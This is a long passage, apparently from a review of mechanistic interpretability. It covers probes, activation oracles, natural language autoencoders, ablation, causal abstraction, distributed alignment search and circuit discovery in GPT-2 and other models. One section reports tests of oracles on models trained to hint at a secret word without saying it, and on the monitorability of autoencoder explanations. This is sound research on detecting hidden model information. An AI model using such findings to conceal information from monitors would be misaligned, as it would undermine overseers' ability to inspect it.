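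Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% when trained on a version of the network with random weights. This comparison addresses much of the worry that a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity, because probes of the same size were far less accurate on the untrained network.

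In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that linear probes could read the board from the network's activations when trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose above 99% in the later layers. Earlier linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to predict the disc's colour. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Colour is therefore the opposite of the XOR of ownership and turn, and a linear probe can't read it from those two features for the same reason that it can't read XOR from a and b.

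Both teams also changed the board state encoded in the activations, and the network's predicted moves changed to match, so the network does use this information. But the probes did not show how the network computes the board state. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reports evidence that it uses many separate rules, each applying to particular patterns of moves, rather than one general procedure for placing and flipping discs.

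### Represented but not used

The not-both network for XOR shows that a probe can read a property the network doesn't use. The hidden neurons compute OR and AND, which always add up to a + b, the number of inputs that are on, so a linear probe can read this number perfectly. But the output neuron depends only on OR minus AND, so adding the same amount to both hidden neurons would change the probe's reading but not the output.

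Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar gap in a trained transformer. They gave it a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and trained it to report the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 in both the ones place (D = 0) and the next place up (D = 1). The standard formula is

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

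where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. The formula suggests four quantities to look for: Bᴰ, the quotient N / Bᴰ, the rounded quotient, and the digit itself. Three networks trained from different starting weights answered 99.83% of new problems correctly on average.

Linear probes found all four quantities. Darade and Thorat scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. At the token for D, the probes scored 1.00 for Bᴰ and 0.96 for both quotients. They scored 0.94 for the final digit, late in the network and at the output. Predictions made directly from N, B and D scored only 0.25 to 0.50. These results are consistent with a network that works through the formula step by step. However, probes could also read much of this information from untrained networks with random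 weights, which is a reason for caution.

To see what the network used, the researchers ran it on one problem but replaced the information that the output positions received from the D token with that from another problem. (The next section explains such interchange interventions.) If the D token were passing on a quotient, changing N or B in the other problem should have affected the answer, but it never did in the cases tested. When only D differed, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was readable at the D token, but the output positions used only the digit position from it.

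A separate search for the connections the network needed suggested that N, B and D mostly travel separately to the output positions and come together there. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, so the network may still compute a quotient at the output. Their result rules out the route the probes had made look likely. It comes from small networks trained on a single task, but it shows that even near-perfect probe scores at plausible places in the network can suggest the wrong mechanism.

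How strongly a network represents a feature can also be misleading. In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann trained networks to output several features at once. Some were simple weighted sums of the inputs, and others needed a more complicated calculation such as XOR. The networks learned to compute both kinds accurately, but the simple features accounted for much more of the variation in the hidden activations. Features that the networks learned earlier or saw more often also tended to account for more of it.

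A researcher who ranked features by how much of the variation they explained would therefore underrate the complicated ones, even though they mattered just as much to the task. Sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, since capturing whatever varies most can reduce their reconstruction error most. *Representation Biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate values carry the whole computation but look meaningless to anyone without the key.

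### Finding the inputs that share an activation

A probe can only find a property that someone thought to test for. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, avoid choosing one in advance by looking for all the inputs that produce nearly the same activation. For an activation z, this set is

{x : distance(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where f(x) is the activation that input x produces and ε is a small threshold. Whatever the inputs in the set have in common is information that the activation preserves, and whatever varies among them is information that it has lost.

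This method can distinguish the two XOR networks. In the not-both network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations, so those activations don't show which input is on. In the one-alone network, those two inputs produce different activations, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same ones. A linear probe for XOR would succeed on both hidden layers, so it wouldn't reveal this difference.

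Real networks have too many possible inputs to check them all, so Huang and colleagues train a second model, a decoder, to generate inputs that are likely to produce a given activation. They run each generated input through the original network and keep it only if its activation is close to the given one. The decoder could still miss inputs that would pass this test. They check for this by listing the inputs exhaustively in one case, and by writing counterexamples to their interpretations in others.

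The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that counts how often a letter appears in a string. At one point in the first layer, strings with three or four copies of the letter had similar activations. After that layer's MLP, only strings with three copies had activations close to those of an example with three, so the MLP had made the count more precise. In the next layer, strings with similar activations had the same count but different letters, so the network had kept the number and mostly dropped the letter. The researchers then confirmed these steps by intervening on the network.

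They examined 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had interpreted by other means, and disagreed with those interpretations for only three. But a person still has to choose ε and decide what the inputs have in common, and the decoder for GPT-2 had seen only one type of sentence. The results therefore have some of the same limits as lists of top examples.

### Describing activations in words

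Another approach is to train a language model to explain activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take in activations alongside an ordinary question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The training data included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task of predicting the words before or after the activations.

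The researchers tested these oracles on secrets they already knew. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This kind of test matters because an oracle might otherwise succeed by text inversion, reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that. In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, against about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracles were recovering some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong.

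Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles often answer even when they have little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced this problem by asking each question ten times and keeping only answers that came up at least eight times. On the secret-word test, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer after filtering. Vague answers are harder to filter out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the oracles' written answers were too generic to check.

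Oracles need training questions with known answers, which are hard to obtain for activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training two models together at Anthropic. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions receive higher rewards. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of dictionary entries. In the models they tested, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

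A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but some of the description's claims may still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested it. The true description of an activation gave a better reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, when chance is 50%.

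False details are also common in practice. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders released by Anthropic and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in their descriptions. When they trained their own autoencoders, the problem grew worse as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Even so, another model given only a released autoencoder's description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support might also be true of the network's internal state, though that is much harder to check.

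Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over specific details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They also tested some descriptions by editing them. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is better evidence than the reconstruction score because it connects the content of the description to what the model does next.

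Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built further tests with known answers. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not otherwise report. The descriptions were less helpful in explaining mistakes. In one test, the model answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the description whether the hint had caused the mistake. The researchers had determined this by running the model again without the hint. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised them much. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have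 done without the hint.

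## How do interventions show that the network uses what was found?

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe has found, researchers change the activations during a run and see what happens to the output. The simplest change is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. An interchange intervention instead gives the part the value it has on a different input. This is more informative because a hypothesis about the part then predicts a particular new output, whereas ablation usually shows only that performance gets worse.

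### Three ways to remove a part

When researchers remove a neuron's activation, they have to put another value in its place, because the next layer requires a number as input. The choice of value determines what the experiment tests. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, so the neuron is always off. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over many inputs, so the neuron stays at its usual level but carries no information about the current input. Resample ablation uses the neuron's value on another, randomly chosen input, so the neuron carries information about the wrong input.

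The answers can differ even in the not-both network for XOR, which outputs 1 when OR − AND − 0.5 is above zero. Suppose the four inputs are equally common and a researcher ablates the OR neuron.

| Replacement for OR | Inputs the network gets wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 50% |
| 0.75, the average | (0, 0) | 25% |
| Value on a random input | (0, 0) three times in four, (0, 1) and (1, 0) one time in four | 31% |

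The neuron turns the output on when one input is on and keeps it off when neither is. A researcher who tried only zero ablation would find just the first of these functions, and one who tried only mean ablation would find just the second.

All three methods can also put the network in states it never reaches in normal use. Mean ablation sets OR to 0.75, a value a threshold neuron never has. Zero-ablating OR on the input (1, 1) leaves AND on while OR is off, a combination no input can produce. Resampling gives OR a value it can normally have, but taking that value from (0, 0) produces the same impossible combination. In a trained network, if a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero changes it more than any real input does. Training never shaped the network's behaviour in such states, so a wrong output there may be weak evidence of the neuron's normal role.

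An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that when a researcher ablates one part of a language model, later parts that are normally inactive can take over. The ablated part would then look unimportant even though the network usually relies on it.

### Circuit probing

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) search for the neurons that compute a variable, then ablate them. They train an on-off switch for each neuron in one attention or MLP block, leaving the network's own weights fixed. Training adjusts the switches until the block's outputs fall into clusters, one for each value of the variable, and a penalty keeps the number of active neurons small. The researchers check the clusters on new inputs, then reverse the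 switches to remove the selected neurons and keep the others, and see how the network's behaviour changes.

One test of circuit probing used a one-layer transformer trained to compute the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Because a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b), the network could square the numbers first or begin by adding and subtracting them. As with XOR, correct outputs don't show which method it used. Circuit probing found a² and −b² in the attention block with near-perfect accuracy, and found no sign of a + b or a − b. Ordinary probes gave the same result, and ablation confirmed that the network relied on the selected neurons.

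In a second experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained one network on two arithmetic tasks that shared an intermediate variable. A nonlinear probe could also read a variable that was irrelevant to the current task, while circuit probing and linear probes could not. Removing the neurons for the shared variable ruined performance on both tasks. Removing those for a variable that only one task needed ruined performance on that task but left some ability on the other.

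This kind of ablation is supposed to show what the network would do if it didn't compute a given variable in a given block. It does so only if the selected neurons serve no other function, which Lepori and colleagues accept is unlikely to be entirely true because neurons are often polysemantic.

### Swapping a value between inputs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records an activation, then runs the network on the base, replacing the corresponding activation with the recorded one.

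We can test whether the XOR network uses the not-both algorithm, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), by running it on a base input, (1, 0), and replacing the AND value with the one from a source input, (1, 1). On the base, OR is 1 and AND is 0, so the output is 1. On the source, AND is 1. If the network uses this algorithm, the replacement should change the base's output to 0. In the not-both network, the output neuron then receives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is below zero, so the output is 0 as predicted.

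One match is weak evidence. The one-alone network has no AND neuron, but if a researcher mistook its first hidden neuron for one, the same swap would change that neuron from 1 to 0 and the output would again be 0. More pairs of inputs are needed to tell the networks apart. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction:

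IIA = matching pairs / all pairs tested

With four bases and four sources, there are 16 pairs. The AND neuron in the not-both network matches the algorithm on all 16. Each hidden neuron in the one-alone network matches on only 10 (62.5%). A neuron with no connection to the output would match on 11 (69%), because the algorithm often predicts that the swap will make no difference. An IIA of 69% would therefore be no evidence here, and a score from a real network is equally hard to judge without such a baseline.

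### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses to define when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a network.

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and choosing an input counts as an intervention too. Two translations connect the models. The first, τ, converts a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, for example by treating an activation above 0.5 as "true". The second, ω, converts an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every permitted intervention i,

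τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

where run(M, i) means the values of all the variables when model M runs under intervention i. The left side intervenes on the network and then translates the result. The right side translates the intervention and then applies it to the algorithm. Both must give the same state. In the XOR example, i sets the inputs to (1, 0) and the AND neuron to 1. Running the network and translating gives OR true, AND true and output false, and so does running the algorithm with its AND value fixed at true.

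*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, though some neurons may belong to none.

In practice, researchers can test only some of the permitted interventions, usually with values from real inputs, and they use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how closely the condition holds. Even meeting the condition does not guarantee a simpler description because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, every circuit is an interpretation of itself.

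### Distributed alignment search

Constructive abstraction assumes that each variable has its own neurons, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons that also encode other variables. Suppose a layer has two units with the values (OR + AND)/√2 and (OR − AND)/√2. Swapping the value of either unit changes both OR and AND. But (first unit − second unit)/√2 equals AND, so a researcher can swap AND alone by changing the activations only along that direction.

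For a direction v of length 1, the swap is

new activation = h_base + (p_source − p_base)v

where h_base is the layer's list of activations on the base, and each p is the projection of a run's activations onto v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction v. It makes many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts v to reduce the disagreement. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the network and the algorithm stay fixed, and only the alignment between them changes. For a variable that needs more than one direction, DAS learns a rotation of the whole layer and swaps several of the rotated coordinates.

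Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find structure that swapping individual neurons would miss. However, it selects a direction because swapping activations along it produces the predicted outputs, and researchers then cite those same outputs as evidence that the network uses the direction. A direction could produce those outputs even if the network doesn't normally use it.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

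Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it is always 0, although it could affect the output. The third copies the input to the output.

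If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would give the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed. Instead, the swap activated the dormant second unit because the disconnected first unit has different values for the two inputs.

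Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the order of the names, and that the MLP layer between those heads contributes little. They used DAS to find one direction for name order in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream, then used each to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared, on a logarithmic scale where values above 100% mean the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

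| What the researchers swapped | Preference lost | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that doesn't itself change the MLP layer's output. Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLP layers because so much of their activation space has no effect on their output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so this is true of at least three quarters of the space's dimensions.

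Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. When they removed that part from the third unit's direction in the copying network, the swap moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the unit that does the copying would also be an illusion.

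That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it, as the swap formula requires, gives an output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the test can't distinguish the two in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the two directions' roles. They argue that the equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate components.

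The two sides also disagree about how to score the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of about 4% a failure to find anything, since the model normally gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They add that a model could lose half of its preference for a name without changing its behaviour, by going from 50.5% confidence to 50.25%. But GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference, with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. Losing 46.7% of that preference on a logarithmic scale would leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial shift even if it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the loss of preference because several parts of a network often contribute to the same decision, and three shifts of this size would together reverse it.

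When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found name order in the residual stream, with an IIA of 70%, and almost nothing in the MLP layer, despite their disagreement with Makelov and colleagues. It therefore seems sensible to compare the effect of swapping a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole component. If an MLP layer passed on the order of the names, swapping the entire layer should usually have some effect, and here it had almost none. Two pathways within a layer could cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in layer after layer.

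Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction trained this way can succeed just by making the network return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. This advice applies to any use of DAS.

### When the translation can be any function

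DAS looks for variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and each possible output must be reachable from some state of that layer. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

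Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted translation can compute the algorithm itself. If a layer's activations identify the input, every intermediate value the algorithm would compute is some function of those activations. After a swap, the translation can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm predicts. Powerful probes have a similar problem, since they can compute a XOR b from a layer that holds only a and b.

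The theorem does not apply to the small XOR networks because they lose information. In the one-alone network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden activations, so no function of those activations can recover AND. This exception does not extend to transformers. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly preserves its whole input at every layer, if we ignore numerical rounding.

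Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer held the intermediate comparisons in a simple form. Nonlinear translations scored close to 100% in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. They scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

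The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the name-completion task. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But nonlinear translations matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. A model with random weights can't be following an algorithm for choosing names, so the algorithm must have come from the translation.

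Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear translations, they may miss nonlinear variables, as linear probes can, and evidence is growing that networks have some. If they allow any translation, they learn nothing from success. Linear translations followed the 410-million-parameter model's real performance more closely as it learned the task, which counts in their favour. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so the translations may have performed part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations when there is independent reason to think that the variable is linear, and otherwise some balance between accuracy and simplicity. Probe researchers have argued for years over how to strike that balance and still disagree.

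Another restriction is to test the translation on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that one can learn it from a limited sample or that it will work on other inputs. The nonlinear translation did well on new sentences containing familiar names, but its score fell to a low level when the names were also new. The test is therefore demanding only if the new inputs differ from the training inputs in a way that matters.

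*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) simplifies a network by keeping some of its activations and replacing the mechanisms behind others. It then uses a fixed translation that only reads off the activations it kept. Because the translation isn't trained, a high score can't come from fitting it. However, the simplified model is still written in the network's own units, which a person may not be able to interpret.

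### Linear translations can fail too

Allowing only linear translations does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping activations along a direction halfway between that one and the neuron's would make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, a rule that no competent model of English follows.

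The construction resembles the copying network, but here the direction that steers the output doesn't have to be dormant, and the model may use it regularly for other purposes. The altered activations may even be ones the model often reaches from other inputs, so checking for unusual states won't always expose the problem. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They prove that linear translations can be used to find one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

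They then found the false gender rule in Pythia-1B, a real language model with no added neuron. Rotations had an inconsistent effect on the verb. The researchers had more success when they gave the translation slightly more freedom, by also letting it stretch and combine two of the rotated coordinates.

Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, so their second case is more worrying. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. A standard interpretability benchmark includes the plausible hypothesis that a language model does the same. If it does, replacing that 1 with the 0 carried in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations can't produce this result reliably, but the slightly more flexible translation can. By the usual standard, a researcher would conclude that the model computes a carry there.

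Sutter and colleagues ablated the two-dimensional space that their translation had found to check whether the model used it. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random spaces of the same size. They also moved the activations to many different points in the space and recorded the model's answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a direction at right angles to it changed the answer by 10. With the same method on real subject-verb agreement, the directions were not at right angles, and the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

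The ablation is strong evidence that the model doesn't need this space for addition, but not proof, because other parts of the model may compensate for the loss. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, because the model could store one nonlinearly. A linear search would miss such a variable, and an unrestricted search could appear to find one even if it didn't exist.

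## How are circuits found, and what do they explain?

To explain a whole behaviour, researchers need to know which parts of the network work together and how information passes between them. Swapping one variable at a time can't show this. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads, MLP layers or learned features. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. To test the claim, they ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit still produces the behaviour.

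### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for a good circuit. F(M) is the full network's average score on the task, and F(C) is its average score with everything outside the circuit C ablated. M∖K and C∖K are the network and the circuit with a set of parts K ablated.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
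| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\| is small for every set K of parts in C |
| Minimality | For every part v in C, there is a set K of other parts in C for which \|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)\| is large |

Suppose a network contains two copies of the not-both network for XOR and outputs 1 if either copy does. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful because it gets all four inputs right. But it isn't complete, because it leaves out the other copy, which the full network can also use. If a researcher sets the included copy's output to 0, the circuit always outputs 0 and gets only two inputs right, while the full network still gets all four right.

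A circuit with both copies is complete and also passes the minimality test. Removing either copy alone makes no difference, but each becomes essential once the other is gone, which is why the minimality formula lets the researcher remove other parts first.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task from the previous section. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The researchers measured the gap between the two names' scores, which averaged 3.56.

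One way to do the task is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that they believe carry out this algorithm. In the example, information passes through the main classes of heads in roughly this order:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
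| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Find "went" by the information left there, and also record the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Collect this information and steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |

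The researchers worked backward from the output. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another sentence, but only along chosen routes through the network. This separates the head's direct effect on a later part from its effects through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

Three name mover heads had the largest positive effect on the output. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To check whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

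Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, but the position has the greater effect. Some of the position information comes from induction heads, which were already known to continue repeated sequences by helping the model predict B after A B … A. In this circuit they supply a position instead, so a head's role in one task can be a poor guide to its role in another.

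### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight heads with the largest direct effect backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them already behaved much like name movers, while others did different things, such as attending to both names equally. The researchers suggest that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

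Researchers call this effect self-repair. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) suspect that it also occurs in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's attention heads to change one of its answers, but needed fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from adjusting their attention.

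The circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name. It also looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the network differ most, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original preference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1%.

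A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that make the correct name less likely, came within 0.1 of the full network's score, while the larger circuit missed it by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would therefore have looked better, although it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit's scope depends on how the researchers ablated the attention heads outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three different names. This removes information about which name appears twice but keeps the information that a name should come next. They also left the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not how it completes the whole sentence.

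The three-step algorithm only partly explains even that choice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But GPT-2 still preferred the right name 77% of the time, whereas an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have had none left to choose from.

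The circuit became the field's standard example, but later researchers have questioned whether one circuit can explain the task at all. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created variants of the task, for example with three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They used an automated method to find a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, then tested each circuit on another variant. Of the seven pairs compared, six transferred in only one direction and one did not transfer at all. This suggests that Wang and colleagues' account may not extend to every sentence that a person would consider an example of the same task. It doesn't refute their account of their own sentences, because the circuits tested were newly found ones, not the original 26 heads.

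### Searching automatically

Finding a circuit by hand takes many experiments, so researchers have automated the search. One early method, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), removes edges one at a time, and the edges it keeps form the circuit. It leaves an edge out if the task score stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's score, and otherwise restores it (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

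ACDC can miss duplicated mechanisms. In the network with two copies of not-both, it could disconnect one copy without affecting the score but would then have to keep the other, so it would return a circuit that is faithful but incomplete. ACDC is also slow, because it runs the network again for every edge. GPT-2 small has on the order of ten thousand edges and Llama 3.1 8B about a million, according to Rai and colleagues.

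Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge from the same few runs. It compares a clean input with a corrupt one, such as the same sentence with different names. The score for the edge from u to v is

s(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u and x_u′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupt inputs, and L is the task score. The gradient ∂L/∂x_v measures how quickly L changes as v's input moves away from its clean value. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two outputs gives a first-order (linear) estimate of how much L would fall if the edge carried the corrupt value.

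This can go badly wrong when the network is not close to linear. Suppose the output neuron in the not-both network gives

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−10z)), where z = OR − AND − 0.5

This is a smooth version of the threshold. On the clean input (1, 0), the output is 0.993. If the edge from AND carries its value from the corrupt input (1, 1), the output drops to 0.007. But the curve is almost flat at the clean input, so the formula gives the edge a score of only 0.07, although its real effect is 0.99.

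A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over m points between the corrupt and clean values:

s(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂x_v, with the gradient at x_v′ + (k/m)(x_v − x_v′)

With ten points, the estimate for the AND edge is 0.99. Seth and colleagues recommend this version as the default for their software, although it takes more compute because it calculates the gradient m times.

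### How ablation changes the score

Researchers usually judge an automated method by the faithfulness of the circuits it finds, but faithfulness depends on how they ablate the rest of the network. For example, one possible circuit for the not-both network keeps only the OR neuron, and another keeps only the AND neuron. Their accuracy on the four inputs, if all are equally common, is as follows.

| Replacement for the missing neuron | OR circuit | AND circuit |
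|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| Its average value | 75% | 75% |
| Its value on a random input | 69% | 69% |

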